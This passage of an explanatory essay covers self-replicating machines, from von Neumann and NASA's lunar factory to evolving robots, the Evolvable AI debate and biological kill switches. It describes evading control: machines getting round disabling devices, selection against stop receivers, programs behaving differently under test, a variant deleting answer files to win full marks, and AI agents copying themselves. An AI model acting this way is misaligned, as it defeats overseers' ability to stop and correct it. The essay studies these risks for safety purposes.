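The new machine gets its tape from the copier, not the constructor, so the tape doesn't have to include a description of itself and its length is just $m$. A living cell does something similar when it follows its DNA to make proteins and separately copies the DNA for its offspring.

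The same trick works in a sentence: *Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows that instruction produces the same text. The quoted words serve once as an instruction and once as text to copy. Programmers call a program that prints its own code this way a quine. Zhang and colleagues match its parts to von Neumann's.

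Von Neumann described his machine with floating parts only informally. For a rigorous proof, he used an infinite grid of cells, each with 29 possible states, and designed a pattern that builds a copy of itself in the empty cells nearby. The proof shows that self-reproduction is logically possible, but it doesn't address the engineering, because building on the grid only means changing the states of cells, and the supply of cells is unlimited.

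### How a change passes to later copies

A useful machine does more than reproduce, so Zhang and colleagues add a module $D$ for everything else. In a patrol robot, $D$ would include the wheels, the cameras and the patrol software, and the tape would become $\phi(A+B+C+D)$.

Suppose an engineer changes the wheel diameter on the tape from 10 to 12 centimetres. The constructor gives the next robot larger wheels, and the copier gives it the altered tape, so all its descendants have larger wheels too. If a robot's wheels wear down to 9 centimetres, its offspring still get wheels of the size specified on the tape.

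A copying error can take a generation to show. If the error is only in the tape that the controller attaches to the new robot, the robot's body is normal, because the constructor followed the other copy, but its offspring will have the fault. An inspector who tests only the new robot's body would miss the error, so someone also has to compare the tapes.

An error in $A$, $B$ or $C$ usually leaves a robot unable to reproduce, which ends its line, but an error in $D$ may not affect reproduction. This is a problem for control because the receiver for the guard's stop command is part of $D$. A robot without a receiver could reproduce just as well and pass on the defect, and selection would then determine how common such robots became.

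### Closure

Von Neumann's machine had an unlimited supply of finished parts. The more complicated those parts are, the less work the machine does to copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse in another robot that is otherwise complete.

Closure is the share of the parts, materials, energy and information a system needs to copy itself that it can supply without outside help. A patrol robot that builds a copy of itself by bolting together a delivered kit, charging from the mains and following an engineer's program has very little closure.

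Parts are difficult because it takes machines to make them, and those machines have parts of their own. Suppose that making each part on a list adds an average of $k$ new parts to the list. A list of $n$ parts then grows to

$$n + kn + k^2n + \dots = \frac{n}{1-k},$$

provided that $k$ is below 1. A list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 if $k$ is 0.5 and to 10,000 if $k$ is 0.9. If $k$ is 1 or more, the list never ends. Industry as a whole does make all its own machines, and NASA's *Realization*, another part of the same study, describes industrial societies as very large replicating systems made up of people and machines. Nobody knows how small such a system could be.

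Chips are the hardest parts for a machine to make. A chip weighs a few grams, but making one takes extremely pure silicon, clean rooms and some of the most precise machines in existence, so a robot that made its own chips would need most of an industry. Motors are easier, but they need insulated wire, strong magnets and accurate bearings, and a humanoid robot may have dozens of them. Even robot companies depend on other industries for motors. The head of the robot maker Reflex told the Hindustan Times that the market for consumer drones had produced the smaller, stronger motors that now move robots' arms and fingers.

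The RepRap project, which began in 2005, produced a 3D printer that can make a substantial fraction of its own parts, according to IEEE's *Self-replicating Machines*. These are mainly plastic pieces, and the owner still has to buy the motors and electronics and put the printer together.

Measuring closure by weight can be misleading, because a robot that is 99 per cent complete by weight but has no chip doesn't work. Earlier studies that Freitas and Gilbreath cite found that factories in space could make 90 to 96 per cent of what they needed. The rest would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

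### NASA's factory on the Moon

The NASA team asked whether a real factory could reach full closure using only lunar soil and sunlight. Its design starts with a 100-ton "seed" that lands on the Moon and takes a year to unpack into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots bring in soil, a chemical plant separates it into useful materials, and other sections cast, cut and assemble parts. Paving robots melt the ground into a floor, and a canopy of solar cells covers the factory. The factory then makes 100 tons of its own components in a working year, enough for another seed.

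Whether it can get the materials depends on how much soil it has to process. For each element $n$, the study calculates

$$R_n = \frac{O_n}{E_n I_n},$$

where $O_n$ is the element's share of the finished machine, $I_n$ its share of the soil and $E_n$ the fraction that the plant recovers, which the team set at 0.93. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of the soil in the study's table. If copper wire made up 1 per cent of a factory's weight, the plant would have to process about 750 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of factory. Aluminium makes up 6.8 per cent of the soil, so the same weight of aluminium would take less than 0.2 kilograms. The design accordingly uses aluminium wire, with spun basalt as insulation.

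Most of the soil a factory needs to copy itself goes to supplying the last few per cent of its materials. A factory made from 18 elements needs 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to get all its materials, while one made from the 84 elements of American industry needs 2,984. Either could get more than 90 per cent of its materials from 14 kilograms or less per kilogram of machine. Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that it may be cheaper to import the rest.

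The design is good evidence that such a factory is possible in principle, but weak evidence that this one would work. The team estimated that the seed would weigh between 63 and 146 tons. At the top of that range, a factory producing 100 tons a year would take almost 18 months to copy itself. The team calls the figures crude. The conference abstract *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) keeps the 100-ton factory but proposes launching only a 10-tonne seed, which would grow to full size before copying itself.

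### Switching the factory off

The NASA team proposed putting a counter in the factory's instructions so that factories stop copying themselves after a set number of generations. People on Earth could also send a signal over a special channel to cut the main power line of one factory, a group of them or all of them. Freitas and Gilbreath expect cutting the power to be comparatively easy, because a factory's electricity comes from a central source, while every cell in an animal produces its own energy.

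They are less confident about machines that weigh between 100 and 10,000 kilograms, which could be difficult to stop once there are many. Their suggestions include predator machines that take apart the surplus and machines that stop reproducing when they become crowded. Patrol robots are much more like this group than like a lunar factory, because each carries its own battery and nobody can stop a hundred of them by cutting one cable.

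The power cut also has to last through the factory's own maintenance. A factory that repairs itself needs to examine its wiring, and a simple repair routine could treat a deliberate power cut as a fault and restore the current. The team settled on four abilities a machine would need to find and get round a disabling device inside it: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing programs and reconfiguring its own hardware. A machine that lacked any one of these probably couldn't do it. This was more reassuring in 1980 than it is now, because language models routinely write programs, although an ordinary patrol robot still can't rewire itself.

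Hiding the device wouldn't solve the problem either. If the designers leave it out of the factory's description, the constructor won't put it in the next factory. If they include it, the factory will contain the plans for its own off switch. Someone could install the device by hand in each new factory, but then the factories would no longer reproduce without people. The team also doubted that secrecy would work, because the computer scientist Richard Laing had shown that a machine can reproduce by inspecting itself, without a stored description.

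People may also become unwilling to use an off switch that works. Freitas and Gilbreath ask whether anyone could unplug all the world's computers, and the same question would apply to lunar factories that supplied much of the Earth's energy.

### What people have built so far

| System | What it made | What it started from | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecubes, Cornell University, 2005 | A copy of a four-cube robot | Finished cubes containing motors, magnets and software | Made the cubes, planned the movements and supplied cubes at fixed points |
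| Xenobots, 2021 | Clumps of cells that could gather more cells | Loose, living frog cells | Built the first parents by hand and supplied the cells |
| Semi-automated fabricators | Robots of different designs, but no second fabricator | Printed bodies and ready-made motors, sensors and computers | Made the ready-made units and helped with assembly |
| Truss robots, Columbia University, 2025 | Larger robots, but no copies | Finished motorised links, including some from other robots | Designed and made the links |
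| UBTECH's factory in Liuzhou, China, 2026 | Humanoid robots, but no second factory | Manufactured components | Worked alongside the automated equipment |

The Molecubes come closest to von Neumann's idea of a machine that picks up parts and joins them. A tower of four cubes bent over, picked up new cubes and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. The unfinished tower helped by bending too. But each cube was already a small robot containing the complete program, so the tower didn't have to make parts or copy a tape of instructions. It did only a little more than a machine that completes a copy of itself by inserting a fuse.

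TRT World reports that xenobots swim around a dish and push hundreds of single frog cells into piles, which become new xenobots a few days later. A supercomputer calculated that parents shaped like Pac-Man would do this best, and the biologist Douglas Blackiston built them. These xenobots produced four generations of descendants. The cells carry a frog's DNA, but no part of the process copies a description of the Pac-Man shape. Xenobots therefore lack the copied description that, in von Neumann's scheme, would let a designer's change pass reliably to later generations. They are also easy to stop, since they can't reproduce without a supply of loose cells.

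The semi-automated fabricators come from research on robot evolution. In one British and Dutch project, a 3D printer makes a robot's body and a mechanical arm attaches ready-made "organs" such as wheels and sensors. The fabricator is completely different from the robots it produces. This makes control easier, because switching off the fabricator ends production no matter how many robots it has already made.

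Columbia's truss robots consist of bars that lengthen, shorten and join at their ends with magnets. One pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it more than 66 per cent faster downhill. Robots that take parts from each other can repair themselves or grow, but they can't increase the total number of parts. If every robot needs one computer, a fleet that only swaps parts can never have more working robots than computers.

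The factories are much larger but no closer to self-replication. According to AOinform, UBTECH's plant has a stated capacity of about 10,000 humanoids a year, with one leaving the line every ten minutes. Each robot takes much longer than that to build, since the final test alone takes more than four hours. At six an hour, the plant would reach its annual capacity in about 1,670 hours, or roughly 200 eight-hour days. Automated carts and robotic arms do some of the work, but "robots making robots" doesn't mean the factory runs without people.

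The phrase is not new either. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant that the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC planned to open near Lake Yamanaka in November 1980, where robots would make other robots. The company expected it to need only 100 supervisory staff to produce robots and other equipment worth about $70m in its first year. The likely benefit was economic, because cheaper robots increase demand and so encourage more automation. Robots in such a plant do not need to make the chip factory, the motor factory or the building.

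In the NASA study, machines would first copy themselves from supplied parts and subassemblies, then from basic stock such as metal bars, and finally from raw materials. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the team's proposed test of the first step, in which a robot arm and computer would build another arm and computer from subassemblies in labelled places. Gajewski's prediction that a robot will assemble its own siblings in less than two years could come true at this step. This would greatly help a robot manufacturer, but the robots would stop multiplying if the deliveries of parts stopped.

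### How fast copies could add up

Suppose a patrol robot builds a copy of itself every month, and every copy does the same. After $t$ months there are $2^t$ robots, so after 20 months there are 1,048,576. A central plant that makes 100 robots a day produces about 61,000 in the same time. The last column of the table shows what happens if each robot needs a chip and the only supplier can sell at most 1,000 a month.

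| Months | Doubling every month | Central plant | Doubling, but with at most 1,000 chips a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 18,250 | 64 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 36,500 | 3,024 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 48,667 | 7,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 60,833 | 11,024 |

The plant stays ahead for the first 15 months, so a doubling population can look unimpressive at first. After that, even a month's delay adds a great many robots. If the owner stops them in month 21 instead of month 20, there are another million to find. The plant would have added about 3,000 in that month, all built in one place.

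With the chip limit, the number of robots follows

$$N_{t+1} = N_t + \min(N_t,\,1000).$$

The robot population doubles every month for ten months, to 1,024. The robots could build another 1,024 the next month, but they can get only 1,000 chips a month. From then on, growth is linear, at 1,000 robots a month, however many robots are available to build more. If the supplier stops selling chips, growth stops too, without any command having to reach the robots. However, the existing robots would keep running, and this control depends on the supplier keeping accurate records. A second supplier or a large stockpile of chips would weaken it.

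The lunar factory has the same problem if it imports even a small share of its weight. In the study's table, simple doubling gives 512 factories after ten working years. At 95 per cent closure, each new factory would need 5 tons of imports, so doubling that number in a year would take 2,560 tons. The study equates 100 tons with the payload of roughly four Apollo missions, so the imports would require about a hundred such missions, and twice as many the next year if the factories doubled again.

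The study also covers faster growth, in which all the factories work together on each new one. After ten working years, there would be 12,367 factories with a total output of over 1.2 million tons a year. The text gives this time as "just 10 years", but the table counts two calendar years for each working year, which makes it 20 calendar years. The doubling is presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the lunar night.

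Failures slow growth even more than shortages do. If assembling a robot takes 300 steps, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the month's work, a robot completes a working copy in only about 5 per cent of months. After 20 months, one robot would have become between two and three on average, compared with about a million if every attempt succeeded. A fleet would need very reliable robots, or good ways to detect and correct mistakes, before exponential growth became a practical concern.

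### Why software is easier to copy than a body

Language-model agents have already copied themselves between computers in tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes such self-replication among the main risks it assesses.

Copying software is easy largely because somebody else has already built most of what copying requires. Zhang and colleagues point out that a computer file doesn't copy itself but relies on the operating system's copy command, just as a sheet of paper relies on a photocopier. The destination computer also has its own chips, memory and power supply. In terms of closure, the software supplies only information, the easiest part to duplicate.

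The Physical Intelligence model with 3.3 billion parameters takes up about 6.6 gigabytes if each parameter occupies two bytes. An ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second can transfer that in about nine minutes, and the receiving computer can check automatically that every bit is correct. No assembly step in a workshop can be checked as easily and completely. NASA's team estimated that its lunar factory would take 272 billion bits to describe, or 34 gigabytes. The same connection could send that description in about 45 minutes, while making the factory's 100 tons of machinery would take a year.

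Software still needs a computer that can run it, and a spare patrol robot couldn't run one of the largest language models. The supply of suitable computers limits how many copies can run, just as the supply of chips limits how many robots can be built. But millions of computers already exist and are connected to each other, while nobody keeps a large stock of robot bodies without software.

A factory builds the bodies of a robot fleet slowly, but the manufacturer can then send the same control software to all of them in a night. A fault in the software can spread that quickly, and so can a correction once an engineer has found the mistake and tested the repair. Scrapping a robot removes only one body. Copies of its software may remain on the manufacturer's servers, in backups and in every other robot of the same model, so the owner needs a record of where they are.

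## Selection among robots that vary, and limits on their reproduction

A guard can deal by hand with one patrol robot that has lost its stop receiver. The problem grows if robots without receivers leave more copies than robots with them, because variants that leave more copies become more common. This process is called selection. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, take its conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the difference. Selection doesn't require DNA or robots that want to survive.

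A small advantage in reproduction compounds with each round of copying. Suppose that one robot in 1,000 has no receiver for the off switch, and that people switch off a tenth of the others before they can reproduce. The ratio of robots without a receiver to robots with one then rises by about 11% each round, and after 66 rounds most of the robots have no receiver. That would take five and a half years at one round a month, but less than three days for software that copied itself every hour. Using the switch more often speeds this up. If people switched off half the robots with receivers in each round, robots without them would be the majority after ten rounds.

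Antibiotics kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels expect the same pattern in AI systems that reproduce. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they warn that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes it.

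### How robots evolve

Engineers can also use selection on purpose. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) describes a process in which every robot has a digital specification that serves as its DNA. It lists the shapes of the printed body parts, the positions of the motors and sensors, and the properties of the control software. A computer produces a new specification by randomly changing one parent's specification (mutation) or mixing two parents' specifications (recombination). A semi-automated fabricator, like the one in the British and Dutch project, then builds the robot. Somebody measures how well the new robot does its work, and the robots that do better are more likely to become parents.

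An owner might start with 20 patrol robots that differ in wheel size, camera height and cornering speed. After a week, the five that checked the most doors per charge become parents. One of their offspring gets its wheel size from one parent and its camera height from another, with a random change that adds 3 centimetres to the height. The owner builds 20 offspring, takes the older robots apart for their chips and motors, and repeats the process. After ten rounds, the owner has built 200 offspring.

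This waste is one reason engineers usually run the evolution in simulation and build only the best designs, as the GOLEM project did in 2000. In the Robot Baby Project of 2016, physical robots shared a space with their offspring, though none of them had sensors. Eiben and colleagues think evolving robots would be most useful in places that engineers can't easily visit, such as deep mines, nuclear plants and other planets, where the robots could adapt to conditions that nobody knew in advance. There is much less reason to evolve robots for a warehouse, which engineers can easily visit and study.

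Eiben and colleagues call this "second order engineering", because people design the process that designs the robot. The engineer chooses the available parts, the kinds of mutation and the measure of success, but not the resulting design. If an evolved patrol robot takes dangerous shortcuts, the best explanation may be that its ancestors checked more doors that way. This makes the robot harder to predict and, as Eiben and colleagues point out, makes it harder to say who is responsible for it.

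They distinguish three risks. Multiplication is uncontrolled growth in the number of robots until they use up space, energy or materials. Maladaptation means that robots evolve harmful ways of doing their task, such as taking houses apart for stone or cutting up car tyres for rubber. Domination is a gentler risk, in which robots that are more capable and more even-tempered than people end up arranging people's lives, as a parent arranges a child's.

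Maladaptation seems the most pressing of these, because it can happen in a well-run facility whose robots never reproduce anywhere else. Multiplication would require robots to obtain chips and machinery on their own, which is very hard at present. Domination has the least to do with evolution, since people could just as easily hand their decisions to conventionally designed robots. Eiben and colleagues stress that evolved robots wouldn't need human-level intelligence to do harm. Individual ants and wasps aren't clever, but large numbers of them can do a great deal by working together.

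### What evolution has produced inside computers

Most of the evidence comes from software, where evolution is fast and takes few resources. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects 32 cases that surprised the researchers who ran them. In 1994, for example, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that moved quickly over land, scoring them by their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped for legs or a snake-like wriggle, but the creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, because a falling tower moves fast. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

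Another project evolved repairs to faulty programs and scored each repair by comparing its output with a file of correct answers. One variant deleted the answer files, so the scoring software had nothing to compare and gave full marks to that variant and all its competitors. An owner who breeds patrol robots should therefore keep the scores where no robot can reach them.

Lehman and colleagues picked surprising cases, so their collection doesn't show how often breeding goes wrong. But in both projects, people chose the measure of success and still bred something they didn't want.

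The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer, without setting a measure of success for its programs. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes starting with one program of 80 instructions in a memory with room for 60,000. The program located its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved that much space and copied itself there. Once about 375 programs had filled most of the memory, Tierra began removing some to make room for others. It also flipped a random bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

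One such flip turned the marker for a program's copying routine into the marker for the program's end. A program with this fault measured itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring had only the first 45 instructions and no copying routine. The offspring couldn't reproduce alone, but they could run the copying routine of a longer program nearby. They were also quicker to copy because they were shorter. Ray called them parasites. They usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, and Ray's laptop could execute more than 12 million an hour.

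Then 79-instruction programs that resisted the parasites became common, until a 51-instruction parasite evolved a way around the resistance. Hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine overwrote the parasite's record of its own position and length, and from then on the parasite made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger.

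Ray had designed only the ability to copy. The parasites succeeded by losing part of it, which is the most relevant result for robots. A stop receiver adds weight, uses power and takes time to assemble, but does nothing to help a robot reproduce. If robots built one another without inspection, they could lose their receivers just as the parasites lost their copying routine, even if nobody ever used a receiver to stop a robot.

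Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly for safety. Its programs were only data to the real machine, whereas programs that evolved on real computers might be hard to eradicate. Ray also doubted that ordinary software would evolve much, because nearly every random change to a program breaks it. Most random changes to a robot's wiring also stop it from working. This high failure rate offers less protection when a language model proposes the changes, since many of its edits to a program work.

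Avida, a later system, combines self-copying programs with rewards set by people. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, researchers can give a program extra processor time for a task such as adding two numbers, which lets it copy itself faster. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study how programs cope with frequent mutations, so he had to stop them from simply evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

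The speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They seemed unable to reproduce, so they passed the test. Ofria then gave the test random inputs like those in the normal environment. The speeds still rose, because some programs performed the rewarded tasks only part of the time. A program that did a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of appearing slow during the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by comparing programs with their ancestors in the normal environment and deleting any that would have copied themselves faster.

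These programs were not aware of being tested. The test deleted fast programs that showed their speed and spared those that happened not to, which then multiplied. A robot breeder's safety test could have the same effect, even on robots too simple to deceive anyone.

### Whether AI is leaving the breeder's control

*Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (April 2026), names the two ways variants can spread. In a breeder setting, people set the measure of success and control reproduction, as Sims did. In an ecosystem setting, variants copy themselves and their surroundings determine which ones persist, as in Tierra. Ofria's experiment had elements of both. Müller and colleagues argue that AI development is moving from breeder settings towards ecosystem settings, as developers use evolution to search for better models and build agents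 that can deploy themselves. They say that even very simple systems reliably evolve cheating, parasitism and deception in ecosystem settings.

Their paper appeared in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, where Boudry replied that AI is still thoroughly domesticated. Companies, regulators and customers all favour helpful, obedient systems. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a set of coding agents that rewrite themselves, people choose the tests that determine which agents survive, so Boudry considers it breeding, however automated the process is.

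Müller and colleagues consider the comparison with farm animals falsely reassuring. Farmers selected animals for traits such as fur colour and milk, which don't affect people's ability to control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what has given people control over animals. Boudry again answers that chess computers have become no harder to control.

Müller and colleagues and Boudry also disagree about what happens when there is no single breeder. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy and modify it, and Müller and colleagues think the result looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that dogs and crops also came from thousands of separate breeders. Those breeders produced many kinds of dog because they wanted different things, and Boudry thinks varied demand makes AI systems less likely to all become selfish. If a criminal breeds an AI for attacks,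 the harm comes from the criminal's intentions, not from blind evolution.

This answer works well for traits that people choose deliberately, but less well for traits they select without noticing. Suppose a thousand warehouse owners each keep the patrol robots that complete the most rounds. Obeying a stop command takes time away from a robot's rounds, so robots that respond slowly to the command complete slightly more of them. The owners may all breed robots that are harder to stop, even if their tastes are very different. Unlike anyone facing an ecosystem setting, though, an owner who notices the problem can change the measure the next day.

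Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry mostly accepts this, but points out that dog breeders managed well enough for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. However, a fault in a control program affects every robot that runs it, unlike a bad temper in a single dog. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot fails less than once in a million trials, its maker would need about three million trials without a failure.

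The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution can also do damage, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels. Boudry would still accept a narrower rule for irreversible catastrophes. The objection is weak against limits on self-copying machines, because few useful products depend on machines that reproduce without supervision.

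Boudry finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually "go feral", reproducing outside human control after an accident or because somebody releases them. The result would probably be an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. A reader of Boudry's essay added that feral dogs still wag their tails, since they descend from animals that people bred. But *The Selfish Machine?* itself gives most computer viruses as an example of copying without mutation. If most viruses don't evolve, the lack of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence about AI systems that do.

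Both sides distinguish breeding from uncontrolled evolution, consider uncontrolled evolution dangerous, and would ban the release of self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close AI is to an ecosystem setting, and about whether breeding can go badly wrong before AI reaches that point.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think the distinction will be hard to enforce until regulators can measure it. They would assess every system for five properties:

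- whether it can create new copies or instances of itself
- whether changes to its memory, tools, code or policies persist and pass to later versions
- whether anything generates variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification
- whether rewards, sales or survival favour some variants over others
- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through a browser, cloud computers or a robot

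Many ordinary robot fleets would have four of these properties. If patrol robots learn on their rounds, and their manufacturer sends the best-performing version to the whole fleet, then the software varies, inherits changes, undergoes selection and acts on the world. The missing property is the ability to make copies without the manufacturer. This supports Rana and Singh's idea of assessing the whole system, not just the model. But their thresholds are less precise than the name suggests. They include bans on agents that obtain cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. These rules are sensible, but they don't specify how much variation or selection is too much.

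### Limits on reproduction and how they could fail

Eiben and colleagues would allow robots to reproduce only in one centre or a few. Such a centre could count the robots, cap the number it builds each day, test them before release and halt all production with a single switch. The switch would fail if robots could reproduce elsewhere, a possibility that Eiben and colleagues call the "Jurassic Park scenario" and consider very unlikely. People could bring this about more easily than robots could, because a robot's specification is a file. A competitor or thief with the file and a suitable printer could open a second centre without a switch.

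Halting production also leaves the existing robots at work, and selection can continue among them. The simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* illustrate how a population can change in this way even though its members never reproduce. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, 50 might ignore recall messages. If the messages bring in half of the others each year, those 950 fall to about 59 in four years, while the 50 disobedient robots remain. The disobedient share rises from 5 to 46 per cent without any copying. But only about 109 robots are left, and people can go out and collect them.

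Some owners will want to stop their robots from evolving without shutting them down. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012) suggest a "freeze switch" for this in *Embodied artificial evolution*.

A centre can screen each robot twice, first as a specification and then as a finished machine. Checking a specification takes little effort, and the centre can delete a failed one before building anything. This check can find a missing stop receiver, but not a bad habit that depends on millions of the control software's parameters. Testing the finished robot might find the habit, unless selection favours robots that show it only outside the test, as happened to Ofria. Repeating the test helps if the bad behaviour is common. A robot that misbehaves in half its tests has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten in a row, but one that misbehaves in 1 per cent of them has about a 90 per cent chance.

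Ofria's eventual solution suggests that screening should continue after release, with records of each robot's behaviour and ancestry. If one robot develops a dangerous fault, the owner can use its family tree to identify which relatives to recall. Rana and Singh propose similar records for AI agents. A weakness of these records is that they depend on the robots' own data. Eiben and colleagues think evolving robots are more likely to stop sharing that data than to find a secret way to reproduce, and suggest building in a recorder like an aircraft's black box. An inspector would have to check that each new robot's recorder worked, because a recorder can be lost as easily as a stop receiver.

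The owner could also control the supply of a part that every robot needs, such as the chip whose limited sales slowed the fleet's growth in the earlier example. Stockpiles, theft or a substitute part could defeat this control. Biologists use the same idea when they engineer bacteria to depend on a rare nutrient, though *Biocontainment efficacy redefined* points out that such bacteria can still grow in nutrient-rich surroundings. Robots are easier to control in this way, because a single mutation may free a bacterium from its dependence, but no small change to a patrol robot's specification would enable it to make chips. A controlled part is probably the hardest of these limits for robot bodies to evolve around, but it does much less to limit software.

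Designers could also prevent variation by rejecting imperfect copies. Boudry and Friederich note that cells make about one error per 100,000 letters when they first copy their DNA, then correct most of these errors through proofreading and repair. Computers can do far better by calculating a short fingerprint of the new file and comparing it with the original's. With a 256-bit fingerprint, a damaged copy would match by accident about once in $10^{77}$ cases, so a fleet could make copies for centuries without an undetected accidental change.

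Fingerprints don't prevent deliberate changes, because anyone who alters the original can calculate a new fingerprint for it. The owner therefore needs a protected list of approved versions that the robots can't edit. Fingerprints also don't detect badly soldered joints, worn parts or anything a robot learns after release. Variation can also come from sources other than copying errors. In Tierra, once the community was complex enough, evolution could continue without random bit flips, because parasitic programs copied inaccurately and moved pieces of code from one program to another.

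A facility that wants its robots to evolve has to accept some changes, but it could require exact copies of the stop receiver and its software while letting the wheels and mast vary. A part that varies could still interfere with one that doesn't. If robots with thicker metal bodies survived more collisions, evolution might eventually produce a metal shell that blocked the signal to a perfectly copied receiver. The inspector would have to check the receiver and also test whether the whole robot stops.

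Eiben and colleagues also discuss giving robots built-in values, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For instance, robots might have no desire to reproduce outside the centre. This is a reasonable extra precaution but a poor one to rely on, because selection acts directly against it. A robot that holds the value less strongly will leave more copies whenever it gets the chance. Eiben and colleagues would therefore check that each new robot still has the right values. Nobody can yet read a robot's values reliably from its parameters, so the check would again depend on tests of behaviour.

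The people in charge may also become fond of the robots. Eiben and colleagues suggest that robots could evolve big eyes, appealing movements or endearing sounds, because people would give such robots extra energy, let them reproduce or hesitate to switch them off. The robots wouldn't need to plan this, because the fleet gets more appealing if guards tend to scrap the ugly ones first. Some people might come to see the robots as a form of life and halting their reproduction as killing a species. A company could give the decision to someone who doesn't work with the robots, but that person would know less about how they behave.

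### How many locks are enough

Since any of these limits could fail, a cautious designer would combine several. If a lock fails in each copy with probability $p$, independently of the other copies, the chance that it fails somewhere among $N$ copies is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}.$$

A lock that fails on average in one of every million copies has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once among a million copies. If each robot has two such locks and they fail independently, both fail in the same copy on average once in $10^{12}$ copies, so the chance of this happening among a million copies is about one in a million.

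Real locks often share a weakness. The last column of the table shows the results if one failure in every hundred disables both locks at once, perhaps because they depend on the same chip.

| Copies made | One lock | Two independent locks | Two locks that share 1% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in a million | 1% |
| 100 million | Almost certain | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |

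With this small overlap, the second lock makes an escape only about a hundred times less likely, rather than a million times. Two different kinds of lock, such as a controlled chip and a central factory, are therefore usually better than two copies of the same lock.

Robots can also inherit a failed lock. A robot whose first lock has failed is still secure, so nobody may notice, but all its descendants start with only one working lock. Once there are a million descendants, the chance that the second lock has failed in at least one of them is again 63 per cent. Inspectors therefore need to check every lock in every generation, not only whether a robot has escaped.

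Biologists have measured how often such locks fail in engineered bacteria. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* describes 18 strains that need a supplied chemical, theophylline, to survive. When the researchers withheld it, between about one cell in 560,000 and one in 34,000 grew anyway. Most of these figures were at the experiment's detection limit, so the true rates may be lower.

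Combining several methods can reduce escapes to about one cell in $10^{10}$, according to *Biocontainment efficacy redefined*. The US National Institutes of Health suggests a limit of one in $10^8$, which is 100 times higher. But a litre of dense culture can contain a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 would escape at the suggested limit and about 100 at the lower rate. The paper acknowledges that an escape rate of zero may be impossible.

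Bacteria can also carry a kill switch, a set of genes that kills the cell under chosen conditions. Such switches tend to disappear for the same reason that a robot population might lose its stop receivers. *Genetically stable kill-switch using “demon and angel” expression construct of essential genes* explains that the toxic genes are slightly active even when the switch is off. This harms the cell, so mutants with a broken switch grow better and take over.

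Backup parts help keep kill switches working. In *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes*, researchers built two switches for a probiotic strain of *E. coli*, added spare copies of important components, and supplied a closely related strain to compete with any bacteria that survived. One switch responded to temperature as well as to a chemical, so it also killed bacteria after they left a mouse's body. According to *From Microbial Switches to Metabolic Sensors*, switches of this type can reduce the number of bacteria in the mouse gut more than 100,000-fold, although that could still leave 10,000 survivors out of a billion.

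A kill switch can break in more than one place. *Towards the development of a CRISPR-Cas9 based kill switch for Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports that yeast cells that survived the switch had mutations both in the guide molecule that directs the cutting enzyme and in the genes the enzyme was supposed to cut. The paper also notes that laboratories define escape rates differently, which makes it hard to compare switches. In *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) expect that making soil bacteria depend on several separate mechanisms could push escapes below detectable levels, but they warn that such predictions still rest on strong assumptions.

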